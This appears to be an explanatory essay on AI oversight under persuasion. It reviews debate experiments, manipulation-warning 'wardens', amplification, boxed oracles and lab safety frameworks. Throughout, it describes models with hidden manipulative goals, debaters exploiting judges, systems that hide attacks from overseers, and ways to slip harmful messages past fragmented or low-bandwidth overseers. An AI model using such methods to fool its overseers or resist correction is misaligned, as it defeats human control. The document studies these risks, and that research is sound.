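Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate could supply better rewards for training. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, commented on it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

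For three of the five model pairs, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no clear change. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Further rounds of argument did not help.

In the two pairs without a benefit, the critic seems to have made the judge less likely to check the solution itself. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge showed signs of checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised what the critic had said instead of testing it. A human overseer might well make the same mistake. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs of models.

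### A warden who warns the user

A warden is an AI model that reads someone's conversation with another AI and privately warns them if it sees manipulation. It can't block anything, and unlike a debater, it isn't trying to win. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people in four role-played decisions, such as whom to hire and how much access to give a coding assistant. In half the conversations, the AI advising the person had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired.

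The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was monitoring. The effect was smallest in the hiring task, where it could have been due to chance. In simulations with AI models playing the users, wardens reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to between 10.8% and 13.5%, and the weakest wardens did nearly as well as the strongest.

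The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, which succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often. If falling for manipulation and ignoring good advice are equally bad, a warden is worth having only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If falling for manipulation is 100 times worse, one in 400 is enough. A warden therefore makes much more sense for decisions about a power grid than for choosing a restaurant.

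The adversary could not see the warnings, and nobody had trained it to get past the warden. A system trained to do so might learn to write messages that the warden classifies as harmless, or to turn the user against the warden.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from October 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half held a false general belief about the subject. In the main debate experiment, participants then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant,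 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The trick moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

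The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate between two similar debaters with no special advantage. They also limited each turn to 100 words, which leaves little room for padding. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a trick on one side, and did not ask what people thought beforehand. A debate could make people more accurate overall and still favour whichever side uses more tricks.

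Liu and colleagues also made it easier for the tricks to work. They tested the debates on six AI judges and kept only the debates in which the trick swayed at least one judge and put off none. More importantly, they rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent was still answering the earlier version and had no chance to expose it. The study therefore shows that judges are vulnerable to rhetoric, but it hardly tests the central claim for debate, that an opponent can protect them.

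One result suggests that exposure could help. Of the 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick, 48% sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. But they identified that side after giving their verdicts, so some may simply have named the side they had already rejected.

The more hopeful study also has weaknesses. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished only about nine points apart. After reading a debate, people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

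Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. A developer who uses an AI model in place of human judges, as the safety case does, would have to test that particular model, because debate may not help it even if it helps people.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

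Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets worse as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo points, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating is A and the other system's is B, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equally rated sides each win 50% of the time. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one who is 400 behind about 9%, and one who is 800 behind about 1%.

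These percentages apply to ratings in a particular game, and greater general capability does not always improve a model's play equally in every game. The researchers had language models play four oversight games, including debate, and compared their results with a general rating based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. More capable models were better judges of debates. But on one set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable debaters were hardly any better at beating the judge. These results are mildly encouraging, though the judges were also AI models and the general rating may partly measure how well a model pleases people.

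The researchers then used their results to model a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. The chain works only if every step does, so a chain of four steps that each succeed 85% of the time would succeed only 52% of the time. The researchers calculated that the chance of success was below 52% when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer, and lower for larger gaps. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did best of the four games. These are predictions from a model, since nobody built such a chain.

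### Debaters trained against their judge

None of these experiments tested debaters that were both far more capable than their judge and extensively trained against that judge. Human participants faced ordinary models following written instructions. Such models probably use tricks they learned from human writing. Training on a million debates before the same judges would also teach them which tricks work on those judges.

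Training against AI judges gives some idea of what might happen. Adding a critic had mixed results in the Google DeepMind experiment. Carro and colleagues cite another training run from 2026 in which debate improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. By contrast, Khan found that more persuasive debaters helped judges, though those debaters faced much less pressure to find a particular judge's weaknesses.

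A developer could run a limited version of the missing experiment now. The developer would train debaters with a fixed panel of people as judges, using questions with known answers that the panel can't work out alone, and track whether the panel's accuracy eventually falls. The debates in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so 10,000 of them would take about 1,800 hours of judging, or roughly one person's working year. That may be too few to show the effects of heavy training, but a large AI company could afford many more.

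## Amplification: whether small questions are too small to manipulate

The judge in a debate still reads text from systems trained to persuade her. Amplification tries to avoid this by splitting the question into parts so small that no overseer reads enough of the original message to be manipulated by it. If this works, premise 4 is false.

CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a teaching text from a French AI safety centre, presents amplification as a way to help an overseer, human or AI, with tasks too complex to handle alone. Christiano also hopes to make a group harder to attack than any of its members, an aim he calls security amplification.

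### Why ten copies of a deceived person do not help

Christiano imagines many copies of himself solving a problem together by text. Some of their failures would be accidents. He suggests, for example, that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If the copies fail independently of each other, voting can deal with such failures. Suppose each copy answers badly 1% of the time. A job that needs ten good answers then fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, the result is bad only when at least two of them answer badly, which happens about three times in 10,000. The whole job then fails about 0.3% of the time.

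Christiano calls this reliability amplification. It works only if the good copies can recognise each other's good answers. If they can't, and they pick one of the three proposals at random, the failure rate stays at 1%. A bad copy also mustn't be much cleverer than the other two, or it could persuade them to choose its proposal.

Voting among copies doesn't protect against an attack, because the same attack works on every copy. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade all ten copies that see it. Christiano therefore wants the group to break the argument into parts before anyone reads it.

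Christiano's plan depends on comparing two levels of complexity. The first, k₀, is the complexity of the hardest question that nobody can usefully split any further. The second, k_A, is the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can keep splitting a question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. A successful attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one member. Christiano would next treat the whole group as one member of a larger group and repeat the process until no attack remains that anyone could feasibly send.

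### Measuring complexity by how often a question comes up

Complexity here does not mean length. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person making up questions at random by a mixture of methods, such as typing random characters or asking about something in their own life. Half the time, they think of a question, imagine answering it, and pick one of the smaller questions that would come up along the way. Write µ(Q) for the chance that this process produces question Q. The complexity of Q is then

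k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and a question with one more bit is half as common. "What time is it?" is simple because it is common, while a string of ten random letters is shorter but has a complexity of at least 47 bits. Christiano says this can't be quite the right definition and expects a better one to replace it.

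Under this definition, a smaller question is simple if many larger ones lead to it. "How long does the backup take to start?" could come from a plan for a power grid, a hospital or a data centre.

Suppose answering each large question requires 16 smaller ones. The imaginary person picks a smaller question in this way half the time, and each of the 16 is equally likely, so a large question adds 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 of its own probability to each of them. If only one large question leads to a smaller one, the smaller one could be up to 5 bits more complex, because 32 is 2^5. If 32 equally common large questions lead to it, their contributions add up, and it is no more complex than any of them. With more than 32, it is simpler. Each smaller question therefore has to leave out at least about 5 bits of information about its source, so somebody who sees only the smaller question should have less than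 a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the large one.

This is awkward for step 31. The question about the starting time reveals little about the plan, but someone also has to answer "Is that soon enough, with the alarm off for six hours?", which almost completely identifies it. The group could ask "Is 40 minutes longer than 10 minutes?" instead, but only after someone has noticed that those are the two numbers to compare.

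Splitting also multiplies the number of questions. If each split makes the questions 5 bits simpler, getting from 100 bits down to 27 takes 15 splits. If each split turns one question into 16, the total is 16^15, or about 10^18. No group of people could answer so many, so after each round Christiano would train an AI model to imitate the group and use copies of the model in the next round.

### How many questions people can test

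Christiano estimated how thoroughly a developer could look for attacks. One person making up a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through 2 million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, so a year's work by ten people would find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random questions.

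He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer who knew about the problem. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He doesn't know where between those numbers the danger begins.

| Number of possible questions | Complexity if all are equally likely | Equivalent in arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | Time for one person to try each question once |
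|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | about 27 bits | 2 | 500 years |
| 10^9 | about 30 bits | just over 2 | 5,000 years |
| 10^30 | about 100 bits | between 7 and 8 | 5 × 10^24 years |

A familiar question can be longer than two words and still fit into 27 bits, because people ask it often. Even so, 27 bits is a very narrow channel compared with the 6,600 bits a 500-word message can hold.

Random tests provide little evidence about a deliberate attack if the overseer will answer any question. Suppose 10^8 random questions contain no attack. With 95% confidence, attacks then make up fewer than about 3 in 10^8 of the questions that the process produces. This is reassuring about ordinary users, but if there are 10^30 equally likely questions, about 3 × 10^22 of them could still be attacks. A system trying to find one has no reason to search at random.

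The tests are much more useful if the overseer answers only questions from a fixed list of 10^8. The attacker's skill then matters much less, because the attacker can only choose questions that people have already tried. The testers should work through the list in order, because 10^8 random draws would miss about 37% of it. This would take 500 people one year, which a large AI company could afford.

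Even then, the testers have to recognise when an answer has gone wrong, which is hard if the attack is subtle. An attack can also be a series of messages, and 10^8 questions make 10^16 ordered pairs, far too many to try. The overseer would therefore have to start each question with no memory of the last one, which is possible for an AI imitation of a person but not for an employee. Otherwise, as one critic pointed out, the first short message only has to get the reader to ask for more, as in the one-sentence version of the box game.

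### Judging an argument that nobody has read

Christiano proposed a method called meta-execution for dealing with long messages. A member of the group might receive the question "Does conclusion [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where each letter stands for a text that the member hasn't opened. The member can send a question about one of these texts to someone else, who opens it and may find more unopened texts inside.

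Christiano applied the idea to an imaginary overseer who fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". If different members of the group each see only one word, an attacker can't cause the failure just by sending the phrase. The attacker has to create a situation in which members are likely to write the phrase to each other, and members can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

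An argument that is persuasive but wrong is harder to guard against, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Christiano would have the group look at an outline of how it reached its verdict and ask whether those steps should have convinced anyone. If one step looks doubtful, the group can split it further. But an argument might be convincing as a text, as an outline, and as an outline of the outline, and further splitting would not protect against it. Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example and wasn't sure such an argument would really be misleading.

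The answer about the backup suggests that an outline could mislead without containing an error. Every sentence in that answer was correct, so every step in the outline would be correct too, but the starting time would be missing at every level.

Christiano experimented with meta-execution for programming one summer. The experiments made him more optimistic that people can make decisions this way, but he was unsure whether it was practical. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

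### What a narrow-channel overseer loses

William_S, who gave Yudkowsky the example about mathematical proofs, distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano tended to confuse: a wide-channel overseer, who can read whatever they like for 15 minutes to a day, and a narrow-channel overseer, who can only answer questions from a fixed list. William_S pointed out that a developer could record the narrow-channel overseer's answers in advance and replace the person with a table. Anyone who doubts that repeated table lookups could produce good research should therefore doubt that a group of narrow-channel overseers could.

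Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, used translation to show what it might lose. Someone who learned French from years of examples can translate a sentence on seeing it, but can't explain most of what they know. If nobody sees the whole sentence, nobody can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this, and expected translations to get worse with each round until the system knew no French and had to consult a dictionary. He hoped it could still become as capable as necessary by learning when to rely on outside sources, including human translators. But Dai argued that questioning outsiders brings back the choice between large questions, which might corrupt the outsiders, and small ones, which miss much of what they know.

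Some tasks that seem indivisible can be split. Christiano described three rounds of a game in which two people argued about what was in a picture the judge couldn't see. One player might say the picture showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then that two lines met at the tip of an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. Amplification could in principle use the same chain of claims in reverse, starting from the pixels.

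Dai's more serious objection was that helping someone, like translating, may depend on skills people can't fully explain. An overseer has to notice when a request is ambiguous and guess what the person would object to. Overseers who see only fragments would take requests too literally. If a user asked the system to make money, it might hack into a bank without realising that the user would mind.

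Christiano replied that this would be a mistake rather than a betrayal. He wanted a system that never deliberately works against its user, and he expected it to understand people better as the rounds went on. The distinction matters because an honest system will help people correct its mistakes, but it matters less for decisions like step 31, where the mistake could cause a blackout before anyone noticed.

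In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he gave half of it to Dai for this objection and the discussion around it. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Dai also argued that amplification could not both be aligned and match the best systems, because it would have to split tasks finely to be aligned and less finely to match them. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with particular training techniques. He thought that learning safely from people whose knowledge comes mixed with bad behaviour was a separate problem. That is a reasonable way to divide up the research, but companies that need translation software will still prefer a system that can read whole sentences.

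More recent schemes, such as prover-estimator debate and the procedures of Chen and colleagues, also split tasks, but neither limits how persuasive a single piece can be.

### Harmful programs made of harmless steps

Christiano awarded $3,000 of the prize to a commenter called eric_langlois, who argued that a group can go wrong even if no member does. People who follow simple instructions and pass notes to each other can together carry out any computation that a computer can, so an attacker could use the group as a computer. Return-oriented programming is a similar attack on ordinary software. It adds no code of its own but runs fragments of the existing program in an order the programmers never intended.

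Suppose a message contains a list of numbers and a rule for turning numbers into letters. One member turns 19 into S, another turns 23 into W, and a third joins the letters without looking at them. The group's answer is an instruction to the engineer to switch off the alarm. No member has read that instruction, and each did what the task seemed to require.

In *Prize for probable problems*, eric_langlois adds William Saunders's point that giving each member less to read may make it harder for the group to notice such an attack. Tighter limits on reading protect each member better but may leave the group less safe. Members who saw more could look for suspicious patterns, but they would then be reading the kind of material the scheme is supposed to keep from them.

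Christiano also worried about a related failure that requires no attacker. For example, one member might ask, "What does the user want?" and another might ask what would best achieve it. The first answer is only an approximation, so the plan that scores best by it may involve stopping the user from correcting it, even though both questions sound harmless. Christiano would rather have the second member ask what to do given a best guess that might be wrong. He didn't think common sense would be enough to avoid such failures, and he regarded understanding them as an important theoretical problem.

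A weakness in the group can also pass to the systems it trains. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that weaknesses in the systems that help with training are more worrying than weaknesses in the main system, because a faulty helper can make the main system misaligned. An aligned main system, by contrast, might be able to repair itself. In amplification, each round's helpers are copies of the previous round's system, so developers would have to find a weakness before the next round began.

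### Keeping the overseer ahead of the system

To protect an overseer from the system it is training, Christiano relied mainly on keeping the overseer more capable than the system in every round. He did not expect security amplification to provide this protection. In the first round, a person trains a weak model. The person then works with many copies of it to oversee the training of a second, slightly stronger model. Copies of the second model help to oversee the third, and so on, so after the first round no human oversees a system unaided.

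Under the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used, an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of the time, and one rated 400 points above would win about 91%. Even the stronger overseer would fail about one time in eleven, which is far too often for a power grid.

Besides having greater general ability, the overseer has to know what the system knows. Even a very clever group can't object to a long starting time that only the system knows about. Christiano gave the example of a system that defends a computer network. The system may have learned in training which patterns of traffic let an intruder in, while the overseer sees only meaningless data. If the overseer rewards the system whenever no attack is visible, the system may learn to hide attacks instead of stopping them. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to see some of the system's reasoning as well as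 its output, but acknowledged that there might be no general way to do this.

The system might also overtake its overseer within a round if developers train it to earn the group's approval instead of only to imitate the group. Christiano wanted to allow such training because he doubted that imitation alone could compete.

One critic pointed out that seeing the system's reasoning would not help if the training process, rather than the system's own planning, favored outputs that exploited the overseer's mistakes, because the reasoning would contain no plan to deceive anyone. A defender of the approach replied that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer built from a slightly earlier version should notice the problem while it is still small. The critic doubted that future training methods would always be gradual, and added that in the early rounds, when the model and its helpers are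 weak, even a fairly simple training process might produce outputs that fool them.

The early rounds are at least the easiest to test, because people can still check the answers themselves. A developer could plant misleading answers like the one about the backup and count how many the group catches. If the group misses many of them when the system is weaker than a person, the developer has little reason to trust the group with a stronger system.

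## Whether the objection rules out too much or argues for limiting capability

If a capable enough system can persuade anyone of anything, every oversight scheme eventually fails, and there is little point in counting how many planted errors a group of overseers catches. None of the objection's four premises depends on how debate or amplification works, and hardly anything in them is specific to AI. If the strong version is true, it may therefore rule out more than human oversight of AI.

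### Advisers, courts and accounts of a model's internals

A patient with a rare disease listens to a specialist who knows far more about it than she does. Premise 1 implies that, for any treatment, the specialist could say something that would make her accept it, and premise 2 implies that a clever enough specialist could work out what to say. Her agreement would then be no evidence that the treatment is right for her. The same reasoning applies to students, to investors with a good accountant and to anyone else who learns from a more capable adviser. Courts would be unreliable too, because a brilliant enough advocate could win any case before any jury.

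The strong version also counts against a safety method that doesn't seem to involve persuasion. Researchers would like to check a system by examining its internal computations instead of relying on what it says. A large model has too many computations for anyone to read, so a second AI might study them and write an account in English. But that account is also a message from a capable system to a human reader, who would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the first system's answer about the backup.

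People do learn from more capable advisers, and patients who follow medical advice usually do better than those who ignore it. Some people therefore conclude that the argument must contain a mistake, even if they can't say which premise is false.

Others answer that a conclusion can rule out a great deal and still be true. Physicists reject every design for a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because conservation of energy rules them all out. The everyday cases also involve small gaps in capability. The best barrister in the country may be only slightly more persuasive than the second best, and neither has practised on a million juries. Advice that works in these cases might not work when the gap is very large.

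The comparison with physics makes the objection look stronger than it is, because many measurements support conservation of energy, while nobody has observed unbounded persuasion. The everyday cases also have protections that don't depend on the adviser being unskilled. Most specialists want their patients to recover, and patients can see whether they do. In court, a second advocate answers the first. A researcher can test an account of a model's internals if it makes predictions. For example, if one group of internal values supposedly causes the model to leave out awkward facts, she can switch those values off and see whether the backup's starting time reappears in the answer. Overseers can copy some of these protections however capable the system is, though how well they would work is a separate question.

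### Putting numbers on the objection

The objection that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk its overseers into anything applies to every oversight scheme, so it doesn't help a company choose between them. The company needs to know how much persuasion its reviewers can withstand, how much the system can say to them, and what the system is rewarded for. These vary a good deal. Limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, and some schemes reward a system for exploiting its evaluator much more than others do.

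Suppose ten of every 1,000 plans are unsafe. Under scheme A, a reviewer reads the system's full case for each plan, and approves all the safe plans and 20% of the unsafe ones. Under scheme B, she sees only test results and very short answers, and approves 95% of the safe plans and 2% of the unsafe ones. Per 1,000 plans, scheme B approves 1.8 fewer unsafe plans than scheme A, but also 49.5 fewer safe ones. Scheme B is the better choice if an unsafe plan does more than 27.5 times as much harm as a safe plan does good.

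That is surely true of a power grid but may not be true of a staff rota. The strong version of the objection can't help with this choice, because it implies that a sufficiently capable system defeats both schemes. The company would also need to know how the percentages change as systems become more capable, and nobody has good figures for that.

### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Some people accept much of the objection and treat it as a reason to restrict AI systems. Developers could limit what a system can say, what it gains from being believed, or how capable it becomes.

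*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually get the oracle released, that the oracle can find that answer, and that being released earns it the highest possible reward. These assumptions grant nearly everything in premises 1 to 3. The paper then describes two designs meant to be safe despite them.

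The counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. People ask a question whose answer an automatic system can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle records an answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. Occasionally, say one time in 100, the answer stays hidden for good. The automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

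The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so manipulating readers gains it nothing. Write F for the real outcome and o for the oracle's answer. A suitable reward for a hidden answer is

100 − (F − o)².

On average, this is highest when o equals the average value that F would have if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make without a published forecast, but its forecasts remained wrong about what they made with one. By the same formula, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published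 forecasts would do best to answer 10.5 for that company, because publishing 10.5 would raise the profit to 10.5.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to prevent what it predicts.

It is much less useful for approving plans. If the engineer asked whether step 31 would cause a blackout, the company would have to carry out the plan one time in 100 without reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments, which somebody has to test when the answer stays hidden. Learning is also slow, since 1,000 scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the system's model of the world. This avoids hiding real answers,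 but presumably makes the predictions depend more on the quality of that model.

The design can fail if the oracle's answer corrupts the automatic system that scores it. It can also fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's prediction may account for this and describe a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

A more serious weakness is that the answers people do read can be any length. If the oracle picked up some other aim during training, it could try to manipulate its readers with little effect on its score, because only one answer in 100 counts toward it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a warning that Armstrong himself co-wrote in 2012, that isolating a misaligned oracle offers little safety. The counterfactual design removes one reason to manipulate people, so it answers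 premise 3 only for an oracle that cares about nothing but its score.

### An oracle limited to a few bits

The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", and the oracle is unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI by giving either answer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, so five bits allow 32.

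The engineer could use two such oracles to look for the most dangerous step in her plan. One could choose from steps 1 to 20 and the other from steps 21 to 40, and either could answer "none". Each oracle then has 21 possible answers, which fit within five bits. If the second oracle answers "31", she knows to check step 31 but not why, and she still has to find out about the backup herself.

Somebody also has to score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that when an oracle chooses between research projects, its choice and a randomly picked project should both be funded, and the oracle rewarded for how much better its choice turns out than the random one. Here, the company could examine step 31 and one random step, and reward the oracle for how much worse the problem at step 31 is. This still relies on human judgement, but the oracle can influence that judgement only by naming a number.

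Using several oracles can defeat the purpose of limiting message length. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, designers trust all 32 possible five-bit messages but need a ten-bit answer, so they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if people can verify the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message, because nobody has checked the 1,024 possible combinations. A single oracle could also spread a harmful message over several answers, so each oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer.

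Nobody knows how many bits are safe. If each answer has a one in a million chance of being harmful, a five-bit list has at most about a 1 in 31,000 chance of containing a harmful answer, and a ten-bit list about 1 in 1,000. A 20-bit list has more than a million entries, so the calculation no longer gives a useful limit. The one in a million figure is also a guess, although designers can read every entry on a short list.

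Even a very short answer can be self-fulfilling. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

A short answer can also be wrong. If the engineer asks whether the plan is safe and trusts the reply, a false "yes" does as much damage as a brilliant argument. Armstrong and O'Rourke's model treats only the oracle's release as a failure, so it doesn't cover this case. A low-bandwidth oracle also can't write the forty-step plan or explain what is wrong with it.

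### Systems that know little about people

A system could also be bad at persuasion because it knows little about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the case for such systems in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. People test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. They should trust that result more if the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, because it has had less opportunity to learn what merely looks good to them.

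Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system understands the reviewers well enough to get 60% of its bad designs approved, only 60% of the approved designs are good. Approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the designs are no worse on average.

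Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They also worry about bugs, because predicting people's behavior and manipulating it take much the same knowledge. A small mistake in a system that models people is therefore more likely to produce a manipulator than the same mistake elsewhere. In their toy example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong and the system pursues the opposite of the intended objective. They would rather this happened to a system that solves puzzles than to one that models what people want.

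Keeping knowledge of people out of an AI is difficult and limits what the AI can do. To design a transport system, for example, it has to know something about where people go and how long they will wait. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Language models learn from human writing, so a developer would have to start with something quite different, perhaps a system trained in an environment that a program generates. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't clear how to put such a system to good use.

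Their proposal also conflicts with most oversight schemes. Debate, amplification and approval-based training all teach a system something about its judges. An overseer who comments on a system's reasoning, hoping to make it safer, also teaches it what she notices and what she misses. Developers may have to choose between systems that people can guide closely and systems that know too little about people to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should make this choice early and build systems that model people either very well or not at all.

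A system that doesn't know how to manipulate people may also not stay ignorant. One critic expects a generally intelligent system to learn manipulation from scratch once it becomes useful, as it would any other missing skill, and sees no way to prevent this. A system that never encounters people or learns that they exist would have less reason to start, but it is hard to get much work out of a system like that.

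### AI for science and engineering only

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a narrower proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it reasons about nothing else. Such a model could still be very valuable, for instance by working out how proteins fold.

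In the power grid example, such a system might calculate how quickly a fault would spread while the alarm was off. It would not know that the engineer was in a hurry or which details might worry her. But she would have to turn her problem into a technical question herself, and she might leave out the backup, just as she forgot to ask about its starting time.

Hubinger notes that confining the model's thinking to science might not be enough, because the model could design a second system that does think about people. The proposal also depends heavily on the inspection tools to reveal when the model's thinking goes beyond science. And because the model must not think about people, it couldn't help researchers work out how to align other AI systems with what people want. STEM AI could therefore speed up dangerous technologies without making the next AI system any safer.

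### Rewarding only correct arguments

Even a well-meaning system could be persuasive and wrong, particularly in ethics, where people have no straightforward way to check whether an argument is correct. If developers ask philosophers to rate a system's arguments and train it on the ratings, they select for arguments that philosophers find convincing. To counter this, one forum writer suggests using questions with provable answers and penalising the system whenever it convinces people of a wrong answer.

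Suppose that a convincing argument earns 1 point if it is correct and costs k points if it is wrong, while an unconvincing argument earns nothing. A system that is right with probability r can expect

r − k(1 − r)

points from a convincing argument. This is more than zero only when r is above k/(k + 1). If k is 19, the system does best to be convincing only when it is at least 95% sure of being right.

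The writer doubts that the proposal would work in this form. Training covers only questions that somebody can settle, and the system might behave differently on ethical questions or a decision like step 31. It would also have to know how convincing it was being in order to hold back when unsure. So this method would change when the system uses its ability to persuade but leave the ability itself intact.

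### Persuasion in developers' safety rules

Large AI companies publish rules about what they will do if their models develop dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. It defined four levels of risk.

| Level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI could do with the model |
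|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | Someone who can bring about change across a whole country | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither develop it further nor release it |

OpenAI applied these limits to the level that remained after safeguards, and called the thresholds speculative. The critical level is close to the strong version of the objection, though it refers to "almost anyone" rather than everyone. So for a while OpenAI was committed to something like the limit on capability that the objection seems to call for. But the weak version needs only about the medium level, and the framework allowed release at that level.

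OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced an earlier version in April 2025, doesn't include persuasion among its three main categories. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Only the rules for models help much against a model that manipulates its own overseers, because the other measures are aimed at customers.

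The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no levels, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring might well catch a propaganda campaign, but it comes too late to help people who judge a model during training.

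Loss of control, a separate category in the same framework, is closer to the problem of oversight. One of its levels describes a model that can insert subtle flaws into software without expert reviewers catching them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

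Google moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation.

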